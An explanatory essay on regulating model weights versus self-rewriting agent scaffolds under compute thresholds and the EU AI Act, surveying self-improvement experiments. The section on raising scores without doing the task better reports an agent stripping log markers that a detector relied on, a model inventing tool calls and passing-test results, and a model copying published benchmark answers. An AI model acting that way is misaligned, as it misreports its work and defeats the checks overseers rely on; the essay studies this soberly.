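# Regulating AI model weights versus regulating the agent systems built around them

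## What is the difference between a model and the agent system built around it?

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly apply to a trained model, the neural network at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. The European Union's AI Act and some other laws also use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models face the heaviest duties. An AI agent also includes ordinary software around the model that lets it run commands, edit files and work through a task over many steps. This software can improve without any change to the model, and agents can now write some of those improvements themselves. Whether a rule written for models covers such an agent depends first on which parts of it count as the model.

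### Weights and training

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight or parameter, and a large language model has many billions of them. Engineers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the network processes an immense number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. A language model trains mostly on text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its basic task is to predict the next token.

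Pre-training, the long first stage, runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training refines the result, for instance through further training on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Both stages change the weights. Once training stops, the weights are a fixed file of numbers, and running the model (inference) does not change the file.

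A model on its own takes text in, puts text out, and then stops. It keeps no memory from one call to the next. It can write a request to use a tool but cannot carry the request out, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out. A chatbot is therefore more than a model. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

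### What the scaffold adds

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, the software around them. The paper divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

The system prompt is standing text that the scaffold places before the user's request, covering what the agent is for, what it may do and how it should format its answers. Tools are functions that the agent can use, such as a command line, a file editor or a web search. Memory is text stored outside the model and loaded back when needed. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes notes to a file as it works and loads the start of that file at the beginning of every session. The control loop is the code that calls the model, carries out its tool requests, handles errors and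 ends the run. Many scaffolds can also start sub-agents, each with its own prompt and loop, which do part of a task and return a result.

Usage is not settled. Many engineers say "harness" where others say "scaffold". Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, prefers to separate the two, with "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system that updates both weights and scaffold, treats the words as synonyms for every fixed part of the agent that is not weights. That broad sense suits a legal question better, because the thing to establish is whether the weights changed. The legal vocabulary cuts elsewhere again: an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model and count as an "AI system", according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed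 within the AI Act?*

An agent halfway through a job has built up a long history of commands and results, which affects what it does next. Ren and colleagues do not count this as self-improvement because the history normally disappears when the job ends, and they reserve the term for changes that last. In scaffold-only self-improvement, the agent's own activity changes the scaffold from Σ to Σ′, while θ stays the same. A better system prompt, a newly written tool or a rewritten control loop would qualify if the next job starts with it in place.

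### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a programmer opens a coding agent and types "fix the failing tests". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses this request as its example, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same kind of loop in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on permissions, the name of the current folder and the programmer's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns text, which is either a final message to the user or a tool call. In this case it is a tool call to run the test suite. Nothing runs until the scaffold reads the call and executes the command on the programmer's machine. The scaffold then appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again.

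Now the prompt contains the error messages. The model outputs requests, in turn, to search for the relevant source files, read them, make an edit, and run the tests again. The scaffold carries out each request and feeds the result back to the model. When the tests pass, the model produces a message with no tool call, and the scaffold ends the loop and returns control to the programmer.

The model's weights determine each step, and the scaffold carries it out on the programmer's files. The weights don't change during the task. The agent appears to remember what it did a minute ago because the scaffold, Codex, resends the accumulated history with every call. That history grows, sometimes over hundreds of tool calls, but the model can process only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), so scaffolds replace the history with a summary when it gets too long. Anthropic warns that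 instructions from early in the conversation can get lost when this happens.

### How much the scaffold matters

Regulators have reason to consider scaffolds because the same model can perform quite differently when its scaffold is changed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks from real projects. It also cites a gap of up to 15 points for another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on a related benchmark, and notes that papers present differences of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models.

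In more recent evidence from the same family of tasks, the scaffold made much less difference to scores. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark and ran three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in three scaffolds each, on all 642 tasks. One scaffold offered a single command-line tool and cut off any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing, and had no such limit. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was only 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. Token use varied more for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

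These results conflict less than they seem to. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the repaired tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could have improved their scores very little. On the older benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site with the solutions, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Some older gaps between scaffolds may therefore reflect which scaffolds let the agent reach the answers. The results also cover only coding. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds, with higher values meaning more similar rankings. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, though the web-browsing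 figure is very uncertain.

A cautious reading is that a scaffold can matter a lot, but how much depends on the model, the task and the room left for improvement. All of these comparisons use scaffolds that people designed for general use. The evidence on agents that rewrite their own scaffolds is separate.

### Counting computation

Laws count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, in a week would take more than 50,000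 of these chips.

Training compute is the total spent on training a model. Inference compute is the total spent on running it afterwards. Two rules of thumb, both from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), give a quick estimate of each:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The factors come from counting arithmetic operations. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Training includes that forward pass and a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change if the weights and the inputs to each layer were slightly different. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a coding model from Meta, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes two sets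 of quantities instead of one. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations per weight, bringing the total to about six. Researchers still use this factor of six, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses it to estimate the training compute of language models.

Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If a coding agent built around that model used 2.6 million tokens per solved task, as Kimi K3 did in its more token-intensive scaffold, each task would take 2 × 10^10 × 2.6 × 10^6, or roughly 5 × 10^16 FLOP. The agent would have to solve over a million tasks to use as much compute as training did. The scaffold's own code adds very little to this total. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) applied the same inference rule to an agent, counting both the prompt and the generated text, and found that the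 operations outside the model were negligible.

For agents, the inference rule is only rough. It leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* could ignore because its prompts were short. At 200,000 tokens, an ordinary length for a coding agent's history, that computation is no longer small for most models. Caching reduces the total, since a provider can reuse the work it has already done on the first part of a prompt. The estimate should still be accurate to within about an order of magnitude, which is enough to distinguish a system that crosses a threshold from one that falls short by a factor of a thousand.

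### Why lawmakers count training compute

Lawmakers who want to single out the most dangerous models have no easy way to measure danger, especially in a model that does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available substitute. A developer can estimate it before training begins, from the planned size of the model and amount of data, so duties such as securing the weights can start in time. It is also easy to check, because the firms that rent out the chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

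Training compute also tracks capability, though loosely. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each link is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call the result a "very crude proxy". They want regulators to use it only as a first filter to decide which models to examine, and to choose safety measures after closer testing. The filter also spares small developers. By Heim and Koessler's deliberately optimistic estimate, renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times that. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the main reason for these thresholds is likewise that they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

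The argument is good as long as capability comes mostly from large training runs. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still advised against counting the computation spent on these enhancements, because developers modify models so often that measuring every version would be impractical. They preferred to test the enhanced model instead. That trade-off was reasonable in 2024 but is less reasonable now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

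### Three cases

How much a rule based on training compute leaves out depends on who holds the weights and who controls the scaffold. Three cases cover the main arrangements.

**Case A** is a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and uses agents built on that model inside the company. The agents rewrite their own scaffold (prompts, tools and control code), but the model's weights do not change. The company controls both the model and the agents. It need not release the improved agents to customers, and outsiders may see none of this. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so developers of this size do exist.

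**Case B** is a start-up that rents the same model through an API, a connection over which its software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The start-up sells an agent that rewrites its own tools. It never holds the weights and cannot alter them. The developer sees only part of the agent. In the arrangement Bolin describes for Codex, each request sends instructions, tool descriptions and tool results to the server, but the code that carries out local tool calls stays on the user's side. A developer could therefore notice a new tool without being able to inspect how it works. A small firm can build such an agent, and Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, already offers programmers an experimental example of one that edits its own harness.

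**Case C** is a group that downloads an open-weight model of 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and runs a self-rewriting loop on hardware it controls. The group might be a university laboratory, a company or a few hobbyists. It could retrain the model, as *SIA* did with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but in this case it changes only the scaffold. No requests pass through the original developer's servers, so the developer cannot watch the loop or switch it off.

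## How much can an agent improve by rewriting its own scaffold?

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds have more than doubled their scores on coding tests while the model's weights stayed fixed. But those agents started from weak scaffolds, and on the main test the best of them roughly matched what human engineers had already built around the same model. Gains have usually been much smaller when the starting scaffold or the model was already good.

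### The loop, step by step

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark instead. The name also refers to Darwin because the system keeps many variants of the agent at once, as evolution does.

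The first agent combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model from October 2024, with a simple scaffold. It had a command line and a file editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. The scaffold is a folder of Python code, and the agent's job is to edit folders of code, so it can work on itself much as it would on any other project. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first holds only the original one. It picks at random but favours agents with high scores and few children.
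2. A fixed prompt presents the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, and the test results for that task. It asks for one general improvement, written up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks in the archive's top two then attempts another 140.
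5. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. It does not have to beat its parent.

In the main run, 51% of the child agents could still edit code. People wrote the program that runs these steps, and the agents cannot change it.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, uses a similar rule for picking parents and gives the formula. An agent with score *α* and *n* working children gets the weight

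w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where *m* is the average score of the three best agents. Suppose *m* is 50%. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four children. A childless agent that scores 20% gets about 0.05. The program therefore picks the weak agent about a tenth as often as an untried leader, but it does sometimes pick it.

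Keeping weaker agents seems to help. Two ancestors of the best agent in the main run scored lower than their own parents. The full method reached a final score of 50.0%, compared with 39.7% when the researchers always picked the top scorer as parent and 23.0% when they kept only the latest working agent.

The changes were ordinary software engineering. One child agent gave the file editor a command to replace a single piece of text, and many later improvements built on that agent. Other changes made the scaffold try again if the model had edited only test files, or made it generate several solutions and ask a model to choose the best.

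### Two variations on the loop

SICA, short for Self-Improving Coding Agent, has a simpler way of choosing who does the rewriting. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, always gave the job to the best agent so far. They defined "best" by a formula that counts speed and cost as well as success:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

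Cost and time are capped at $10 and 300 seconds per problem, and an agent that runs out of time loses half its total. An agent can therefore raise its total without solving any new problems. Cutting the average time from 200 seconds to 100 adds as much as solving an extra 17% of the problems. SICA also started with more components than the Darwin Gödel Machine, including sub-agents and an "overseer", a separate model call that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck and can stop it.

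Hyperagents addresses a different limitation, which is that people wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt for proposing improvements, and wrote it for coding. A hyperagent is a single program that contains the code for doing tasks and for making improvements, and the agent can edit all of it. Its initial self-improvement instruction is one line telling it to modify any part of the codebase. Over many iterations, the agents added a memory file for lessons and tools for tracking their own scores. One memory entry recorded that an earlier fix had gone too far, so the latest version was accepting 94% of the research papers it reviewed. The agents could not change the model, the tasks, the scoring or, in the main experiments, how parent agents were chosen.

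The table gives the main experiments. SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked set of repair tasks from real Python projects, and Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in six languages.

| System | Fixed model | Test | Iterations | Cost | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 80 | about $22,000 | 20.0% → 50.0% |
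| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) to rewrite, o3-mini to do tasks | Polyglot, full set | 80 | about $5 per 60 tasks tested; no total given | 14.2% → 30.7% |
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with o3-mini in one sub-agent | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 15 | about $7,000 | 17% → 53% |
| Hyperagents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) to rewrite, o3-mini to do tasks | Polyglot, full set | 80 | 0.89 million tokens per 60 tasks tested; no total given | 8.4% → 26.7% |
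| Hyperagents | Claude 4.5 Sonnet to rewrite, GPT-4o to do tasks | Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 100 | about 84 million tokens, shared with the robot task | 0% → 71.0% |
| Hyperagents | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Writing reward functions to train a simulated robot | 100 | shared with the paper task | 0.060 → 0.372 |

### What the headline figures measure

On subsets of SWE-bench Verified, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20% to 50% and SICA's from 17% to 53%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 200 tasks come from three software projects, with about three quarters from the web framework Django. SICA's 50 tasks are a random sample, which is fairer but small. Its score fell from 44% to 27% between the twelfth and thirteenth iterations, rose to 53% at the next, and ended the run at 51%.

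Picking the best of many agents on a small set of tasks also tends to overstate how good the winner is. Zhang and colleagues checked this for the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. On the 50 tasks used during the run, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. They did not repeat the check on SWE-bench because of the expense.

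The low starting points explain much of the rise. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that their five-minute limit lowered SICA's first scores, and that much of the early improvement came from editing files faster and more cheaply. In both experiments, the starting agent solved a fifth or less of the tasks with a model that could do far better. OpenHands, a human-built scaffold, solved 51.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks used to test the Darwin Gödel Machine, with the same Claude model. So the Darwin Gödel Machine only matched good human engineering on SWE-bench. It did better on Polyglot, where its agent clearly beat Aider, a popular coding tool whose developers had tested it on that benchmark for over a year.

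Only part of the gain appears to have come from agents getting better at improving themselves. In one comparison, the original agent did all the rewriting, so no improvement could feed into the next. That version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. By this measure, about 19 of the 30 points came from ordinary search and 11 from letting improved agents do the rewriting. The 11-point figure is uncertain because a single SWE-bench run is expensive and the paper reports repeated runs only for Polyglot. On Polyglot, the version with the original agent scored 28.0% and the full method 38.0%, and three runs of the full method varied by only a couple of points.

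Even so, the most expensive of these runs cost only $22,000, about 0.3% of the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A start-up like the one in Case B could afford the $22,000.

### What weight changes add

If scaffold changes could do everything that training does, a law that covers only training would miss a great deal. *SIA*, by Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues at Hexo Labs, compares the two directly. The agent that does the tasks uses gpt-oss-120b, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the agent's logs and rewrites its scaffold. When progress stalls, the second model switches to changing gpt-oss-120b's weights by reinforcement learning, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute method that trains a small set of additional weights.

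The three tasks have little in common. The LawBench task is to identify the correct criminal charge, out of 191, from the facts of a Chinese case. The TriMul task is to write fast code for graphics chips that performs a calculation used in predicting protein structure. The last task is to clean up noisy measurements of gene activity in single cells.

| Task (higher is better) | Start | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weight changes | Share of total gain added by weight changes |
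|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 36% |
| TriMul | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 99% |
| Gene-activity data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 20% |

Scaffold changes produced most of the improvement on two tasks and almost none on the third, TriMul. The rewritten TriMul scaffold fed compiler errors back to the model and timed its code properly, but the model kept producing slow code. After the weight changes, the code's running time fell from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that a scaffold shapes how an agent searches, while weight changes affect what the model knows.

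The results are too thin to support a general rule. On LawBench, the scaffold gains came from having the agent build a conventional text classifier, which moved much of the work outside the language model. The paper also describes running the training attempts on LawBench's test cases. If the reward came from those cases, the 70.1% figure overstates how well the agent would do on new ones. On the gene data, the decisive change after training was two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. A scaffold could contain those lines too, but the scaffold search never found them. Weight changes always came after the scaffold had stalled, so the experiment doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved in another order. The paper also doesn't report costs.

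In a survey of self-improving agents, Ren and colleagues suggest that, at least in experimental science, changing the model is more practical where a computer can reliably check the results. In their view, changing the scaffold matters more where the main difficulty is getting access to the right tools, choosing a procedure, or keeping track of evidence from many places.

### Do the gains carry over?

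The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over to other benchmarks, though unevenly. An improvement that worked on only one benchmark would matter little to a regulator. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent and 30.7% for the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The benefit was slight in the other direction, where the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench and the original scored 20.0%.

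The researchers also put different models inside the finished scaffolds, without any further rewriting:

| Test | Model put into the scaffold | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, full set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, full set | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

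Zhang and colleagues take all four rows of the Darwin Gödel Machine results as evidence that the gains generalise across models. The Polyglot rows hardly support that, because gains of just over one point could easily be due to chance. A likely explanation is that the Polyglot scaffold mostly fixed problems specific to o3-mini, the model it evolved with. The SWE-bench scaffold fixed a more general problem, since any model will struggle to repair a large project if it has to overwrite whole files.

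Hyperagents tested whether the skill of improving also carries over to a new task. The researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze their improvement code, and had them build an agent for grading answers to mathematics-olympiad problems. After 50 iterations, the typical grader was 63% accurate, while the unevolved agent typically made no progress (0%). Transferring only the improvement code gave almost the same benefit, and transferring only the task code gave little.

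The contrast is smaller than it looks because every run began at or near zero. The original agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, regardless of how well the model could grade. In a longer test of 200 iterations, the agents could also keep changing their improvement code. Those with inherited code reached 64.0% and those starting from scratch reached 61.0%, a difference well within chance. The inherited code seems to have saved time more than it raised the final score.

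### Where improvement levels off

Zhang and colleagues report that the hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations. They suspect this was because the set of tasks was fixed, and the hyperagents may have had nothing more to learn from it. They also say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". When the hyperagents started from a good grader that other researchers had designed for the olympiad problems, they raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1% in 200 iterations.

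An agent that has stopped improving has not always reached its limit. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent for scientific and mathematical problems that can reorganise its own search. On one geometry problem, it went 35 attempts without beating its best result. It then began to set the computing time for each new attempt according to how much the earlier one had used, and it beat that result. On a circle-packing problem, it made almost no progress for 17 attempts, until it started giving its best arrangement so far to the sub-agents as checked data. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the reorganisations caused the improvements.

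In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), an agent spent 123 rounds trying to improve a robot's skills, but the robot never completed the target task. Individual changes passed rigorous tests, and the agent invented and installed a working search skill without any human-written robot code. But nearly all the accepted changes concerned perception, the first stage of the task, and better perception did not get the robot through the later stages. People also had to repair the surrounding software about twice for every accepted change.

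A stronger model does not automatically solve this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the logs of a research agent's failures and asked it to fix the scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped rules in and out without addressing the main problems. This was one attempt, with no loop to test each change and discard the bad ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine could improve despite a poor success rate because a benchmark filtered out the bad changes. Open-ended research has no comparable test, and in robotics the tests measured the wrong thing. Even in coding, Robeyns and colleagues found that SICA struggled to come up with original ideas and that a poor early idea often led to a series of variations on it.

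### Raising the score without doing the task better

Any process that selects for a score can end up selecting for tricks. A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) sometimes wrote a fake tool call and a fake result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. The researchers used the machine to try to fix this. To detect the fake calls, they had the scaffold add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call.

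One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. Despite instructions to leave them alone, it had removed the log markers that the detector used to find invented tool results, so the model could still invent results without being detected. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing invented tool output from the text. The checking code was hidden from the agents, and the researchers found that cheating was more common when it was visible.

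The main experiments look cleaner, although the prompt that asked for improvements included the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so an agent could in theory have copied answers into its code. The researchers read the logs and changes and found no sign of copying, and the gains on other benchmarks and models make it unlikely. Hyperagents withheld its final test tasks from the agents. A more recent system, AIDE², accepts a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). These precautions are voluntary, and in Case C nobody outside the group would know whether a better score reflected a more capable agent or a broken test.

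### Does a stronger model make the scaffold redundant?

There is some evidence that rewriting a scaffold helps less when the underlying model is already strong. SICA barely improved on two sets of hard questions, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). OpenAI's o3-mini alone scores 87% and 79% on them at its highest effort setting. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the scaffold's additions interfered with the model's reasoning. On Polyglot, an evolved scaffold barely improved the results of two stronger models when it was transferred to them.

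Recent gains on SWE-bench Verified are also smaller than the early ones. A survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), reports that Live-SWE-agent, which writes its own tools as it runs, rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. Another method, which trims the material that the model has to read, rose from 70.6% to 72.0%. These gains are smaller partly because an agent that starts at 70% can gain at most 30 points. The share of failures that each method removed is a more informative measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine removed 38% of them and Live-SWE-agent 16%. But MemCoder, which builds up a memory from a project's past changes, removed 30% by rising from 68.4% to 77.8%. This comparison is only rough, because the systems use different models and sets of tasks.

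The best evidence on the other side is the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the original scaffold, this newer model scored 19.0% on SWE-bench, no better than its predecessor's 20.0%. In the evolved scaffold it reached 59.5%, almost ten points above its predecessor, so the stronger model gained more from the better scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept that newer models need less scaffolding on current coding tests, but argue that a model cannot absorb features such as external memory or parallel work, and that harder tasks will still need them.

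Small models may gain the most from scaffold rewriting. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a result of 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model half the size of the one in Case C. The paper gives no starting score, so it is unclear how much the rewriting contributed. Still, the result shows that agents built on models of this size can now far exceed the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50%, although on a smaller set of tasks.

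Most likely, a stronger model makes particular scaffold features unnecessary, but scaffolds still matter on tasks that remain hard for the model. Dan and colleagues found small differences between scaffolds for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which fits this pattern because both models scored near the maximum on the test.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Before these experiments, discussion of the subject relied on a different measure, the "compute-equivalent gain". A technique has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to review techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5, and some above 20.

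The measure appeals to lawmakers because it uses the same unit as the thresholds. Taken literally, a gain of 5 would let a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^25. But the estimates are from 2023 and are based on a review of published results, not new experiments. They also cover techniques other than scaffolding, including some that change the weights through fine-tuning, and people rather than agents designed the techniques.

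The later experiments keep the weights fixed and let the agent rewrite its own scaffold, so they are much better evidence on scaffold-only self-improvement. However, they report benchmark scores, which can't be converted into training compute without data on how larger models would have done. The Darwin Gödel Machine results allow a cruder comparison between rewriting the scaffold and changing the model. On Polyglot, 80 iterations of rewriting brought o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) into the original scaffold gave 32.0%, so the whole run improved the score about as much as one change of model. On SWE-bench, rewriting added 30 points, while moving to the next Claude model in the original scaffold added nothing. A law that multiplied training compute by a standard allowance for scaffolds would be badly wrong on at least one of these tests.

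### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve often comes up in discussions of agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, although it normally improves other programs rather than its own scaffold. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the method. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better ones, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. The loop resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but AlphaEvolve's programs are solutions rather than agents, so finding a better one does not make AlphaEvolve better at searching.

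AlphaEvolve can still feed back into AI development. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster code for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computation in training, among AlphaEvolve's applications. Faster code could make it cheaper to train the models that AlphaEvolve itself uses, but those models would still go through ordinary training runs that regulators can count towards a threshold.

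AlphaEvolve also needs a lot of human help. Users supply the problem, a starting program and usually the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, found that experts spent many months working out hidden constraints and adjusting the evaluator before its scoring led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Access to the method is a much smaller obstacle. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, and its developers also report good results for the cost with open-weight models.

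### How scaffold gains reach the weights

Training can build a scaffold's improvements into the model itself. Suppose a developer has 10,000 programming tasks with automatic tests. An agent with a plain scaffold solves 20% of them, and after rewriting its scaffold it solves 50%. The developer now has 5,000 successful runs instead of 2,000, and many of the extra ones are for harder tasks. The developer then trains the model on the logs of the successful runs, which contain everything the model wrote, including its tool calls. This makes the model more likely to produce the same steps. The new model may then check its work or try a second approach without a scaffold that prompts it to. The developer can also put the new model in the improved scaffold and repeat the process.

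Each part of this is established practice. Hebbar and colleagues describe a version that keeps the highest-scoring attempts and trains the model to imitate them. They reserve it for cases where successes are too rare for reinforcement learning to learn from, and did not use it in any of their three reported tasks. Agent-RLVR, which the *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* survey covers, gives an agent guidance when it retries tasks and trains the model on the results. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.4% to 22.4%. Neither example shows how much an agent would improve through this cycle if it wrote its own scaffold.

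The developer in Case A and the group in Case C could do this, but the start-up in Case B could not, because it does not have the weights. Once training begins, the process is no longer scaffold-only self-improvement, and Robeyns and colleagues expect a system that changes both its scaffold and its weights to carry greater risks. Davidson and colleagues put the typical cost of fine-tuning at under 1% of the original training cost, but producing thousands of successful runs can take far more computation than training on them. Whether that computation counts towards a threshold depends on how each law defines training compute.

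## How does the EU AI Act divide duties between models and systems?

The EU AI Act places one set of duties on companies that supply general-purpose models and another on companies that supply or use AI systems. An agent is a system that usually contains a model, so both sets of duties can apply, often to different companies. When an agent rewrites its own scaffold, it changes the system but not the model, so the change falls mainly under the rules for systems. Those rules depend far more on a system's purpose than on its capabilities.

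### The definitions

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Those outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. A system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the definition readily covers an agent that edits its own tools.

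Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of different tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The definition applies regardless of how the company supplies the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a more practical test based on training compute. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that passes this test but can do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of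 Justice can settle what the Act means.

Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as an AI system based on a general-purpose model that can serve a variety of purposes. People may use it directly or build it into other systems. ChatGPT is an example.

### Where the model ends

Under Recital 97, one of the Act's opening explanatory paragraphs, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". A coding agent's scaffold adds much more than a user interface.

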